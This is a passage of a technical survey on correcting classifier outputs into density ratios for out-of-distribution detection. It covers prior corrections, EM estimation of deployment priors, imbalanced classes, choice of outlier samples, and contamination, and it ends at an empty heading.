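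Prentice and Pyke (1979), in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*, showed that researchers can fit the ordinary logistic model to case-control data as if they had followed a random sample of people over time, and still get correct odds ratios and large-sample variances for them. Breslow, Robins and Wellner (2000), in *On the Semi-Parametric Efficiency of Logistic Regression under Case-Control Sampling*, credit Anderson with showing this in 1972 for discrete measurements. They also prove that no regular estimator of the slope has a lower large-sample variance than this one, even though the method assumes nothing about the distribution of x.

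Two of their remarks carry over to outlier detection. The large-sample distribution of the estimates is the same whether the investigator fixes the group sizes or lets them vary at random. The population intercept is not identifiable, so the two samples can't be used to estimate how common the disease is. Similarly, a set of known examples and a set of outliers can't be used to estimate the share of outliers among the inputs the detector will receive in use.

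These results assume that the logistic model is correct. When a model is too simple to represent the true ratio, the training weights also affect the slope, because they determine which inputs matter most to the fit. This effect is smaller for a flexible network, but still present.

### Why the actual counts are the right ones

Suppose the developer had instead drawn the training data at random from a pool in which outliers are exactly 20 times as common as B, and got 10,000 outliers and 460 examples of B. The correction should be the sample ratio of 21.7 rather than the true ratio of 20, because the classifier fits the sample it trains on.

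A multinomial logistic model has an intercept bₖ for each class. At the minimum of the cross-entropy loss the derivative with respect to each intercept is zero, which gives

Σᵢ η̂ₖ(xᵢ) = nₖ,

with the sum over all training inputs. The average fitted probability of B is therefore exactly the share of B in the sample, so the intercepts have absorbed 460 and not 500. Using 20 would make every estimate of r_B 8% too low.

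The same equation shows that the sample counts normalize the estimated densities. If each training input xᵢ has mass η̂ₖ(xᵢ)/nₖ under class k, the masses for each class sum to one, which they would not do with any divisor other than nₖ. Dividing an input's mass under class k by its mass under the outlier distribution gives the estimated ratio, (n₀/nₖ)(η̂ₖ/η̂₀).

With weighted examples, both sides of the equation become weighted sums, and the average fitted probability equals ωₖ. For a neural network, the equation holds if the last layer has unpenalized bias terms and training has reached a point where the gradient is zero. Early stopping or weight decay on the biases leaves a gap between the two sides, which a developer can measure by averaging the outputs over the training set.

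Counts do carry sampling error when someone uses them to estimate the shares in a larger population. This happens, for example, when a developer inherits a classifier without its training counts and has to infer them from a random subset of the training data. For a random sample, the variance of log(n₀/nₖ) is approximately

1/n₀ + 1/nₖ.

A subset with 400 outliers and 20 examples of B gives a variance of 0.0525 and a standard deviation of 0.23. The 95% interval for the correction runs from 36% below the estimate to 57% above it, so an r_B of 6.7 could be anywhere from 4.3 to 10.4. Most of the error comes from the small number of B examples, so adding more outliers to the subset would hardly help. The correction has no such error if the counted examples are the ones used to train the classifier.

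### When n₀/nₖ is the wrong correction

The count rule holds only if each class's sample represents that class's density, every example has the same weight, and the loss uses the original labels. Many standard training techniques break one of these conditions. The corrections below refer to the same 5,000 examples of A, 500 of B and 10,000 outliers.

| Training procedure | ω_A : ω_B : ω₀ | Correction for A | Correction for B |
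|---|---|---|---|
| All examples pooled, equal weights | 5,000 : 500 : 10,000 | 2 | 20 |
| Batches with equal numbers of A, B and outliers | 1 : 1 : 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Class weight of 10 on B | 5,000 : 5,000 : 10,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Every example of B repeated 10 times | 5,000 : 5,000 : 10,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Examples pooled, outlier loss multiplied by 0.5 | 5,000 : 500 : 5,000 | 1 | 10 |
| Known and outlier losses averaged separately, outlier average multiplied by 0.5 | 0.909 : 0.091 : 0.5 | 0.55 | 5.5 |

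The last row deserves attention because losses of this form are common in outlier detection. *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), for example, adds the expected loss on known data to λ times the expected loss on outliers. With a background class, such a loss is

L = (1/n_known) Σ_known ℓ + λ (1/n₀) Σ_outliers ℓ,

where n_known is the total number of known examples. Each known example has weight 1/n_known and each outlier has weight λ/n₀. Multiplying by the class sizes gives total weights of nₖ/n_known for class k and λ for the outliers, so the correction is

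ω₀/ωₖ = λ n_known/nₖ.

The correction no longer depends on the number of outliers. With λ = 0.5, the correction for B is 0.5 × 5,500/500 = 5.5. At the input x from the example, this classifier would output 0.354 for A, 0.354 for B and 0.292 for an outlier. Multiplying 0.354/0.292 by 5.5 gives the correct r_B of 6.7, while using the count ratio of 20 would give 24. The error is the same factor of 3.6 for A and B, so comparisons between them remain correct, but any threshold that relies on the size of the ratio becomes incorrect.

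Batch construction has the same effect when a developer computes one average loss over a combined batch. If each batch contains 128 known inputs and 256 outliers, ω₀ is two thirds regardless of the size of the outlier pool. The safest way to find ω is to add up the loss weights by class during training.

Selective sampling within a class is harder to repair. Suppose half of all photographs of B show night scenes, but night photographs were a quarter as likely as day photographs to enter the sample, which holds 400 day and 100 night photographs. Night scenes make up 20% of the sample instead of 50%, so r_B is too low by a factor of 2.5 at night and too high by a factor of 1.6 during the day, and no single constant can correct both. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) recommends weighting each example by the inverse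 of its selection probability, the standard solution in survey statistics. Here each night photograph would get a weight of 4 and each day photograph a weight of 1, which raises the total weight of B from 500 to 800 and lowers its correction from 20 to 12.5. This only works if the selection probabilities are known. Choosing the outliers that are hardest for the current model is also selective sampling, and it changes p₀ itself.

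Changing the labels also breaks the formula. Label smoothing replaces the correct label with a mixture, for example 90% the correct class and 10% an even spread over all outputs. With three outputs, the optimal prediction for class k becomes 0.9 ηₖ + 0.033. Each output should then stay between 0.033 and 0.933, so the uncorrected estimate of ηₖ/η₀ can't exceed 28, however strong the evidence. Subtracting 0.033 and dividing by 0.9 recovers the posterior in theory, but the subtraction magnifies small errors when η₀ is close to zero. Wrong labels, such as those on known inputs in a collection of outliers, have a similar effect.

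Finally, a developer whose training loss already contains the prior correction must not apply ω₀/ωₖ again.

### The inverted correction

The correction is easy to invert by mistake. *Density Ratio Hidden Markov Models* (Quinn and Sugiyama, 2013) estimates ratios for a model that infers a sequence of hidden states from noisy measurements, such as those from a patient monitor. Equation 16 correctly multiplies the posterior ratio of states i and j by p(j)/p(i). The paper later replaces these priors with sample counts, but the printed estimator has nᵢ/nⱼ, where nᵢ is the number of training samples of state i. According to equation 16, it should be nⱼ/nᵢ. We can't tell from the printed formula alone whether the software used in the experiments has the same error.

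In the A/B example, the inverted correction gives r_B = (500/10,000) × (0.20/0.60) = 0.017 instead of 6.7, so an input that is much more typical of B than of the outliers looks like a near-certain outlier. The value for A becomes 0.17 instead of 0.67, which also reverses the ranking of the two classes. The inversion divides each estimate by (n₀/nₖ)², which is 400 for B and 4 for A. This factor is one when the counts are equal, so tests on balanced data won't reveal the mistake.

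The case where class k and the outliers have identical distributions shows which way the correction goes. The input then carries no information about which of the two it came from, so ηₖ/η₀ equals nₖ/n₀ everywhere. The density ratio is one, so ηₖ/η₀ must be multiplied by n₀/nₖ to recover it.

### When the correction doesn't matter

A constant factor doesn't change a ranking, so a detector that ranks inputs by a single ratio has the same AUROC and FPR95 with or without the correction. It also accepts the same inputs if the developer sets the threshold to accept 95% of held-out known inputs. With one known class, the developer can therefore skip the correction in such a detector.

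With several known classes, it matters when the detector compares their ratios. Suppose the score is the largest of the K ratios, and we compare the scores of two inputs, x and y.

| | Input x | Input y |
|---|---|---|
| η_A/η₀ | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| η_B/η₀ | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Largest uncorrected value | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| r_A | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| r_B | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| Largest density ratio | 6.7 | 2.0 |

Without the correction, y looks more like a known input than x does, and the correction reverses that order. Adding the uncorrected values is also a choice of prior, because it gives A ten times the weight of B, as in the training set. Any statement about the probability that an input is an outlier also needs the correction, even with one known class.

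### Adjusting to deployment priors

Once the ratios are correct, moving to a new setting only requires new priors in the inverse formula. Saerens and colleagues give an equivalent rule that starts from the classifier's outputs. Multiply each output by the new prior divided by the training prior, and then divide by the sum so that the results add up to one:

ηₖ′(x) = (πₖ′/ωₖ) ηₖ(x) / Σⱼ (πⱼ′/ωⱼ) ηⱼ(x).

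The density ratios of x stay at 0.67 and 6.7 in every row below.

| Setting | Prior of A, B, outlier | Posterior of A, B, outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.323, 0.032, 0.645 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.60 |
| Deployment with few outliers | 0.475, 0.475, 0.05 | 0.090, 0.896, 0.014 |
| Deployment with many outliers | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.071, 0.714, 0.214 |

The outlier probability falls from 60% to 1.4% in the first deployment and to 21% in the second. x most likely belongs to B even when half of all inputs are outliers.

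With one known class, the new prior is just a new threshold. Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2018), in *Positive-Unlabeled Classification under Class Prior Shift and Asymmetric Error*, prove that a change in the prior is equivalent to a change in the costs of the two errors. Let π be the share of known inputs in training and π′ their share in deployment. Accepting an input when its new posterior exceeds one half is the same as accepting it when its old posterior exceeds

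π(1 − π′) / [π(1 − π′) + π′(1 − π)].

For a classifier trained on equal numbers of known inputs and outliers, this threshold is 0.05 if 95% of the inputs in deployment are known. They prove the result for positive and unlabelled training data, but the argument relies only on Bayes' rule. With several known classes, the ranking by outlier probability can change if the mix of known classes changes, but not if only the overall share of outliers does.

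Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama assume that the user supplies π′, because estimating it requires inputs from the deployment. Unlabelled inputs are often enough.

### Estimating deployment priors from unlabelled inputs

Saerens and colleagues estimate the new priors with expectation-maximisation (EM), an iterative method for data in which some variable, here the class, is missing. In terms of density ratios, the procedure has three steps:

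1. Start with a guess for the priors, such as the training weights.
2. Use the current priors to compute the posteriors of every unlabelled input.
3. Average these posteriors over all inputs. The averages are the new priors, and the procedure returns to step 2 until they stop changing.

Each round of EM increases the likelihood of the unlabelled data. With the ratios held fixed, the log-likelihood is concave in the priors, so if EM stops at a local maximum, as Saerens and colleagues caution it can, that maximum is also global.

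For example, suppose a reading is either low or high, and there is one known class. The reading is low for 80% of known inputs and for 20% of outliers, so the density ratio is 4 for a low reading and 0.25 for a high one. In deployment, 10% of inputs are outliers, and 740 of 1,000 unlabelled inputs have a low reading. If the procedure starts from an outlier prior of 0.50, the posterior probability of an outlier is 0.2 for a low reading and 0.8 for a high one. Averaging these over the unlabelled inputs gives a new prior of 0.74 × 0.2 + 0.26 × 0.8 = 0.36. Further rounds give 0.27, 0.22 and 0.18, and the estimate converges to the correct 0.10.

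Saerens and colleagues compared EM with an older method based on the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier assigns each label to members of each class. The older method solves linear equations for the priors that would produce the observed share of each predicted class. The researchers trained small neural networks on equal numbers of examples from two classes and tested them on data where one class made up 20%. Of the four data sets, Ringnorm is artificial and the other three are medical.

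| Data set | EM estimate of the 20% share | Confusion matrix estimate | Accuracy, unadjusted | Accuracy, adjusted by EM | Accuracy, adjusted with true priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ringnorm | 21.4% | 24.2% | 90.3% | 91.9% | 92.2% |
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 31.3% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 26.2% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 21.5% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

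EM gave the better estimate on all but the liver data, and the adjustment recovered most of the accuracy the true priors would have given. The estimates were also fairly robust to a poor classifier. When the Ringnorm training set shrank from 1,000 to 100 examples, the average error of the posteriors rose by about 0.10, but the estimated share stayed below 27%. Varying the number of unlabelled inputs between 100 and 1,000 made little difference.

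Adjusting when the priors haven't changed can slightly reduce accuracy, so Saerens and colleagues first test for a change. They double the gain in log-likelihood from the new priors and compare it with a chi-square distribution, which has K degrees of freedom for K + 1 classes. On Ringnorm, the test was significant in all ten runs at each of the eight changed priors and in none of the runs with unchanged priors.

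But the test data came from the same class distributions as the training data. EM assumes that p₀ and every pₖ are the same in deployment as in training, and that only the shares differ. This may be reasonable for the known classes, but an outlier detector can seldom count on it for p₀, because the outliers in deployment can be anything, including kinds of input that nobody thought to collect.

In the example with low and high readings, suppose the 10% of outliers are of a new kind that gives a low reading 80% of the time, just as known inputs do. Then 800 of the 1,000 inputs have a low reading, which is what the model predicts when there are no outliers, so the EM estimate goes to zero. If the new outliers always give a high reading, the estimate is 13%. More unlabelled inputs would make both estimates more precise but no more accurate. The chi-square test doesn't help either, because a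 change in p₀ can look like a change in priors or, as in the first case, like an absence of outliers.

*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* addresses a milder form of this problem. It assumes that each class consists of several unknown subclasses and that all changes come from changes in the subclass shares. Applied to outliers, this would let the mix of familiar kinds vary between training and deployment. A kind of outlier absent from the training sample would still have no subclass for EM to assign it to. The EM estimate is therefore best read as the share of inputs that resemble the outlier sample. Estimating the share of all outliers requires labelling some deployment inputs by hand.

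### Imbalanced known classes

Image classifiers are often trained on many examples of a few classes, the head, and few examples of the rest, the tail. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024) examined the mistakes of three detectors trained on CIFAR10-LT, a version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class has 100 times as many training images as the smallest. All three tended to reject images from tail classes as outliers and to mistake real outliers for members of head classes.

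Part of this is a difference between training weights and deployment priors. The CIFAR10-LT test set has the same number of examples from each class, so a detector that keeps the training weights gives too little weight to the tail classes. Jiang and colleagues had already used the class shares in 2023 to rescale the scores of trained networks. Liu and colleagues call that method a heuristic and derive a correction that can also guide training.

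Their detector has the two-model form, with a discriminator d(x) for known against outlier and a classifier qₖ(x) for the known classes. To obtain the probability that an input is known under balanced classes, they multiply d(x) by

β(x) = Σₖ γₖ(x) qₖ(x)/ρₖ,

where ρₖ is the share of class k among the known training examples. The factor γₖ is 1/K if the class densities are the same in the balanced and imbalanced data. Liu and colleagues tried several versions of γ on CIFAR10-LT.

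| Version | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 90.06% | 33.39% |
| Constant γ, applied during training | 89.75% | 32.67% |
| Constant γ, applied after training | 90.34% | 32.10% |
| One learned γ per class | 92.04% | 31.24% |
| Learned γ that depends on class and input | 92.23% | 29.95% |

The constant versions, which use only the class shares, made little difference. Liu and colleagues conclude that γ varies with the input, because the network overestimates the densities of tail classes.

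The A/B example suggests a further reason. At x the discriminator outputs 0.40 and the classifier 0.5 for each class, and the shares are 10/11 and 1/11. With γ = 1/2, β is 3.03 and β times d is 1.21, which is too large to be a probability. Bayes' rule requires β to multiply the odds d/(1 − d), which gives odds of 2.02 and a probability of 0.67. This agrees with the inverse formula when A and B have 2,750 examples each. So even with perfect densities, a factor that multiplies the probability has to vary with the input. The learned γ may supply some of this missing normalisation, along with whatever it corrects in the densities. Liu and colleagues also penalise products above one during training.

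Adding their full procedure to PASCL, an existing method, raised AUROC from 91.0% to 92.9% on CIFAR10-LT and from 68.0% to 74.7% on ImageNet-LT, an imbalanced version of ImageNet. The gains over COCL, the strongest earlier method in their comparison, were smaller, at 0.3 and 2.0 percentage points. They also compared their procedure with that of Jiang and colleagues on Jiang's benchmark, without using real outliers in training. Their procedure reached an AUROC of 86.2% against the iNaturalist photographs, compared with 82.5% for Jiang's.

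Later work has moved towards a background class. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) adds one. The usual alternative is to train a K-class classifier to give outliers the same probability for every class, but the paper calls this uniform target an ineffective prior when the known classes are imbalanced. *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information* still uses a uniform target in the outlier part of its loss.

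The optimum of the loss shows what goes wrong. If the outlier term is the cross-entropy with a uniform target and the two averages are separate, the best output for class k is

(ρₖ rₖ + λ/K) / (Σⱼ ρⱼ rⱼ + λ).

At x, ρ_A r_A and ρ_B r_B are both 0.61, because B is ten times rarer than A in training but has a ratio ten times as high. The classifier therefore outputs 0.5 for each class, whatever the value of λ, and it gives the same output for a point that is certain to be an outlier. Any K-class softmax has this ambiguity, and no prior correction can resolve it, but adding a background class does.

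The correction ω₀/ωₖ multiplies an estimated ratio by the right constant, but the estimate itself may be poor for a class with 50 training images. Raising the weight of those images changes ω, and therefore the correction, but adds no information about where in the input space the class lies. *MARVEL* (2026) argues that the features a network learns for tail classes are sparse and biased towards those of head classes, which makes distances to them unreliable.

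## Choosing the outlier sample

The outlier distribution p₀ is the denominator of every ratio, so changing the outlier sample changes what the ratio measures. Zhang and Wischik call this sample a proxy because developers seldom have inputs from the distribution the detector will be used on. They suggest defining the semantics of the known data as the features the proxy lacks.

Suppose known inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The table compares two choices of p₀: a uniform distribution between −10 and 10, and a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1.

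| | x = −3 | x = 0 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known density | 0.004 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Ratio to uniform outliers | 0.09 | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Ratio to normal outliers | 2,981 | 7.4 | 0.14 |

Both ratios are correct, even though the input at −3 looks the least known of the three against uniform outliers and the most known against normal ones. It looks the most known against normal outliers because it lies three standard deviations from the known mean and five from the outlier mean.

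Li and colleagues use the same two normal distributions to show that a good detector can be a very poor model of the known data. They score inputs by a normal density with variance 1 and an adjustable mean. A mean of 0 fits the known data perfectly, but detection is best as the mean goes to minus infinity, because inputs further to the left then score higher, as they do under the true ratio.

### Uniform noise

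The simplest proxy is noise spread evenly over all possible inputs. Bishop suggested a constant p₀ in the 1990s, and a detector that thresholds the known density uses one implicitly. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give a short proof. Let r be the ratio of all known data to the outliers, and let λ = π₀/(1 − π₀) be the odds of an outlier in training. A perfect discriminator outputs

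p_known(x) / (p_known(x) + λ p₀(x)) = r(x) / (r(x) + λ).

The right-hand side increases with r for any positive λ, so the discriminator and the ratio rank inputs in the same order. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, uniform noise has density 1 everywhere and r equals p_known. Ranking by density is then the same as ranking by a discriminator trained against uniform noise.

This explains much of the poor performance of densities on images. Neighbouring pixels in uniform noise differ by a third of the full brightness range on average, while photographs are much smoother. A network can separate the two by smoothness alone, and it would then accept a house number as readily as a vehicle. Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that such a discriminator can't be expected to provide much useful information about other classes of natural images. They also caution that the equivalence holds for perfect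 models, which training may approach arbitrarily slowly.

Uniform outliers may still be a reasonable assumption in another representation. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ask when a threshold on the known density is optimal. The known density has to rank inputs in the same order as the density ratio, so any two inputs with the same known density must also have the same outlier density. A constant outlier density p₀ meets this condition.

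A normal p₀ with the same centre as the known data but a larger variance also makes density thresholding optimal. If the variance is smaller, as in Zhang and Wischik's example, the ratio falls as the density rises, so ranking inputs by density gives the reverse of the optimal order. This is why the two AUROC values in that example, 0.06 and 0.94, add up to one.

Järve and colleagues hypothesise that some transformation of the inputs always makes the outliers uniform, but finding it would still require knowing p₀. If the outliers have density 1 in the new coordinates, the known density there equals r, so finding the coordinates takes the same information about outliers as estimating the ratio.

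Densities were tested on the internal features of image classifiers, which had not been designed for this purpose. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the density from a diffusion model had an average AUROC of 87.3% on similar outliers and 91.7% on clearly different ones. A nearest-neighbour score, which measures the distance to stored training examples, reached 90.6% and 93.0%. On ImageNet-200, the density reached only 52.2% and 63.8%, compared with 81.6% and 93.2% for nearest neighbours. Fitting a single normal distribution to the ImageNet-200 features gave better results than the diffusion model, so poor training of the diffusion model may explain part of the failure.

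### Altered copies of the known data

A developer who wants the detector to ignore some property of the inputs can choose outliers that share it. Zhang and Wischik describe a method by Ren and colleagues that perturbs known images to destroy their content but keep their background. If background and content are independent, the density of an image is the product of a background density and a content density. The background density is roughly the same for the known and perturbed images, so it cancels in the ratio.

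A file compressor can serve as p₀ in the same way. Serrà and colleagues add the compressed length L(x) of an image, in bits, to the base-2 logarithm of its known density. The sum is the log ratio of the known density to an outlier density proportional to 2^(−L(x)), which is high for simple images. Suppose a photograph has a log density of −18,000 and compresses to 20,000 bits, while a plain picture of a house number has a log density of −9,500 and compresses to 10,000 bits. The density alone strongly favours the house number. After adding the lengths, the photograph scores 2,000 and the house number 500, so the house number no longer scores higher because it is simple.

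Cropping takes even less work. Zhang and colleagues cut random squares 16 to 30 pixels wide from known 32 × 32 pixel images and enlarged them to full size. A crop keeps the image's local texture but loses part of its overall arrangement, so the ratio should be high for images in which whole objects appear as they do in the known data.

### Broad image collections

Zhang and colleagues also tried a universal image set, meant to represent photographs in general. They used 300,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, after removing classes that appear in CIFAR and two other benchmarks.

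Earlier methods estimated this ratio with one or two generative models, often one for the known data and another for p₀. Zhang and colleagues used a single binary classifier instead. They trained it on equal numbers of known inputs and outliers, so its output odds estimated the ratio directly, with no correction for class priors. They didn't use the class labels of the known images. The table gives their AUROC values from 2022, averaged over five runs.

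| Known data | Outliers in the test | Crops as p₀ | Universal set as p₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 98.0% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (objects and animals) | 54.7% | 85.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN (rooms and scenes) | 37.0% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA (faces) | 58.3% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 98.2% | 87.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 47.7% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 95.0% | 83.8% |
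| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 38.5% | 90.5% |

The two outlier samples work about equally well for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but the crops are hardly better than guessing against CIFAR-100. A developer who tested only against SVHN would miss this difference. (A second table in the paper gives 97.2% instead of 98.0% for the crops against SVHN, which is still about as good as the other sample.)

In three of the eight pairs, the crops did worse than guessing. Their results are also hard to explain by any single property the crops might measure. LSUN scenes scored 37% with CIFAR-10 as the known data and 95% with CIFAR-100, although both CIFAR sets consist of similar small photographs of objects and animals. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their crops don't fully represent the range of images with ordinary local features. On greyscale images of digits, letters and clothing, the universal set did at least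 as well as the crops in all eight pairs.

The choice of benchmark somewhat favoured the universal set. Both CIFAR collections are labelled subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images, so the outlier sample was processed in the same way as the known data and the CIFAR test outliers. This matching is useful in training because it stops the classifier from relying on differences in image processing, but developers can rarely match their future outliers so closely. Even so, the result was only 64.4% with CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers. A known distribution with 100 varied classes is more like photographs in general, and the ratios of its test images overlapped heavily with those of the outliers.

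Among methods that used the same auxiliary images, the binary classifier had the highest AUROC in four of six dataset pairs. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the best competing method reached 68.5%. On the easier test against SVHN, a few methods without auxiliary images outperformed it, including one that combined five generative models and reached 100.0%.

Later results are better than some of these figures. Järve and colleagues list an AUROC of 89.7% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 with nearest neighbours, which needed no outlier images. The comparison is uneven because the nearest-neighbour score used features from a network trained with class labels. But this difference suggests that a discriminator might do better if it shared a network with an ordinary classifier. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained the two together, using outliers for the discriminator, and the result was competitive with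 the best methods that train on outliers. When they trained several such methods in exactly the same way, the methods all performed similarly.

Zhang and Wischik report that real auxiliary images also worked better than altered known images in experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues. They believe this is because real images are more similar to the test outliers or overlap with them more. They still considered it an open question how well a proxy generalises to other outliers.

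### Synthetic outliers from image backgrounds

Pei, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Free Lunch for Generating Effective Outlier Supervision*, take their outliers from the backgrounds of the training images. A convolutional network computes a feature vector for each region of an image and normally averages these vectors before predicting a class. Pei and colleagues instead apply the classifier to each vector separately. They treat a region as known if its predicted class matches the image's label, and as an outlier otherwise. In a photograph of a penguin, the regions showing the penguin should count as known and the surrounding snow as outliers.

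A small second output learns to separate the two kinds of region. At inference, the network multiplies this output by the ordinary class probabilities, giving the same product d(x)qₖ(x) as the two-model design. Pei and colleagues report that the method lowers FPR95 by more than 12.5% compared with earlier methods, with negligible training overhead.

Interpreting this output as a density ratio is harder. The discriminator trains on single regions but in use receives the average over all regions, so its training densities describe a different kind of input. The size of the outlier sample also depends on the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier mislabels a penguin's wing, the wing becomes an outlier, so ω₀ changes as the classifier improves. Snow is also a poor substitute for an unfamiliar bird, since the discriminator might learn only to detect that an object is present.

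### Detection without an outlier sample

Quinn and Sugiyama include an outlier rule in their patient-monitoring model that needs no outliers. For each known class i, they fit a function qᵢ(x) to the training data by least squares, with a target of 1 for members of the class and 0 for members of the other classes. Each function is a weighted sum of bell-shaped bumps, or kernels, centred on training inputs, and a penalty keeps the weights small. The outlier score is what the known classes leave over:

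1 − Σᵢ qᵢ(x).

The fitted functions depend linearly on their targets, and the targets for each training input add up to 1. The qᵢ therefore add up to the function that a single fit would give if every training input had the target 1. This sum stays close to 1 where training data are dense. Far from the data, all the bumps fade to zero, so the outlier score approaches 1.

With ten training readings at 0, one kernel centred there and a penalty ρ of 1, the weight θ minimises 10(1 − θ)² + θ², which gives θ = 0.91. At a distance d from the data, the outlier score is 1 − 0.91 exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ is the width of the kernel. A reading of 3 scores 0.99 when σ = 1, so it looks like a clear outlier, but it scores only 0.45 when σ = 3. The kernel width therefore plays the role of p₀. Quinn and Sugiyama choose σ and ρ by cross-validation, which can only use the known classes. In lsanomaly, a Python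 package for this method, users can set both.

The penalty also has a similar effect to training on an outlier sample. Training on outliers with a target of 0 would add the average of the squared function over the outliers to the loss. For uniform outliers and kernels that don't overlap, this average is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is the form of the penalty. The rule is therefore related to density thresholding and depends on the choice of coordinates in the same way.

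Quinn and Sugiyama tested it on a 24-hour recording from each of 15 premature babies in intensive care, with measurements such as heart rate, blood pressure and incubator temperature taken every second. The known classes were normal periods and four common events: a slow heartbeat, an open incubator, a blood sample and a disconnected temperature probe. The task was to find any other clinically significant change. The AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.69 for an earlier model built with extensive medical knowledge. The equal error rate, measured at the threshold where both kinds of error are equally frequent, fell from 0.36 to 0.31.

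This is a real improvement without any outlier data, but that threshold would still misclassify nearly a third of inputs. When the researchers trained two-class versions of the model on examples of each common event, AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.96. The unspecified changes may be harder to recognise, so the lack of examples may not explain the whole gap. The model also used the time order of the measurements, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the outlier rule.

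### Known inputs in the outlier sample

A large collection of real data will usually contain some known inputs. Let ε be their share, and let wⱼ be the share of known class j among them. The density behind the contaminated sample is (1 − ε)p₀ + ε Σⱼ wⱼ pⱼ, with j running from 1 to K. Dividing pₖ by this density, and then dividing the numerator and denominator by p₀, gives the ratio that the classifier actually estimates:

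r̃ₖ(x) = rₖ(x) / ((1 − ε) + ε Σⱼ wⱼ rⱼ(x)).

With one known class, this becomes r̃ = r/((1 − ε) + εr). Its derivative with respect to r is (1 − ε)/((1 − ε) + εr)², which is always positive, so contamination doesn't change the ranking. But it keeps the ratio below 1/ε, which is 20 for 5% contamination.

| True ratio r | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated ratio r̃, ε = 0.05 | 0.105 | 1 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |

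Contamination hardly changes small ratios, but it pushes large ones close together, just below 1/ε. If the contaminated fraction ε is known, for example from inspecting a random part of the sample, the true ratio is (1 − ε)r̃/(1 − εr̃), where r̃ is the contaminated ratio. This correction is very sensitive near the limit. With ε = 0.05, the limit is 20, and contaminated ratios of 19.0 and 19.6 correspond to true ratios of 361 and 931.

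Some researchers contaminate the denominator on purpose. Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, define the relative density ratio

r_α(x) = p(x) / (α p(x) + (1 − α) p′(x)),

which is the formula above with p′ as the outlier density and α in place of ε. They wanted to estimate the distance between two distributions, and they proved that the error of their estimate depends on the largest value of the ratio. This value can be infinite in very simple cases, such as two normal distributions with the same variance and different means. With α = 0.5, it can't exceed 2. In examples with 300 inputs from each distribution, the estimates tended to improve as α increased.

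A detector needs a smaller α, because compression brings the scores of different inputs closer together. At α = 0.95, true ratios of 10 and 100 become 1.047 and 1.052, so a small estimation error could reverse their order. Whether this matters depends on the threshold, since a detector that accepts anything above a ratio of 0.1 doesn't need to separate 10 from 100.

Zhang and colleagues also deliberately contaminated their outlier samples. After removing the CIFAR classes from the universal set, they added the known training images so that p₀ would cover every region where known inputs occur. They don't state what share of the outlier sample these images made up. If they pooled the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 with the 300,000 others and drew from the pool at random, ε was one seventh and the ratio couldn't exceed 7. They treated all known data as a single class, so the contamination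 didn't affect the ideal ranking.

With several known classes, contamination can change the ranking. Suppose 10% of the outlier sample comes from class B and none from class A.

| | Input x | Input y |
|---|---|---|
| True r_A | 10 | 12 |
| True r_B | 0.1 | 20 |
| Denominator, 0.9 + 0.1 r_B | 0.91 | 2.9 |
| Contaminated r_A | 11.0 | 4.1 |
| Contaminated r_B | 0.11 | 6.9 |

The ratio r_A alone should rank y as more typical of the known class than x, but contamination reverses this order. It also reverses the order by the larger of the two ratios, which falls from 20 to 6.9 for y and rises from 10 to 11.0 for x. The ratio of r_A to r_B is still correct for each input, because both have the same denominator. Contamination also preserves the ranking by the sum Σⱼ wⱼ rⱼ, where wⱼ is the share of class j among the contaminating inputs, but a developer seldom knows these shares. They can be very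 uneven, since a collection of web photographs may contain thousands of dogs and hardly any examples of a rare skin disease.

### Where the outlier sample has no mass

The ratio rₖ(x) is finite only if p₀(x) > 0. If p₀(x) is zero and pₖ(x) is positive, the ratio is infinite and a perfect classifier would give η₀ = 0. If every density is zero at x, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined, and the loss doesn't constrain the network's output there. The output is then an extrapolation that depends on the network's architecture and training.

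Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend a p₀ that covers the whole input space, so that the posterior is defined for any input. A developer could meet this condition by replacing 1% of the outliers with uniform noise. (Zhang and colleagues instead add noise to both samples.)

An outlier distribution can meet the condition and still not provide training examples where they are needed. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each value is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the probability that a uniform noise image comes within 0.1 of a given image in every value is at most 0.2³⁰⁷², or about one in 10²¹⁴⁷. In practice, no sample of noise will include an image that close to a particular photograph. A developer therefore has to check whether the outlier sample contains examples similar to the inputs that the detector must reject.

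### Whether the detector answers the right question

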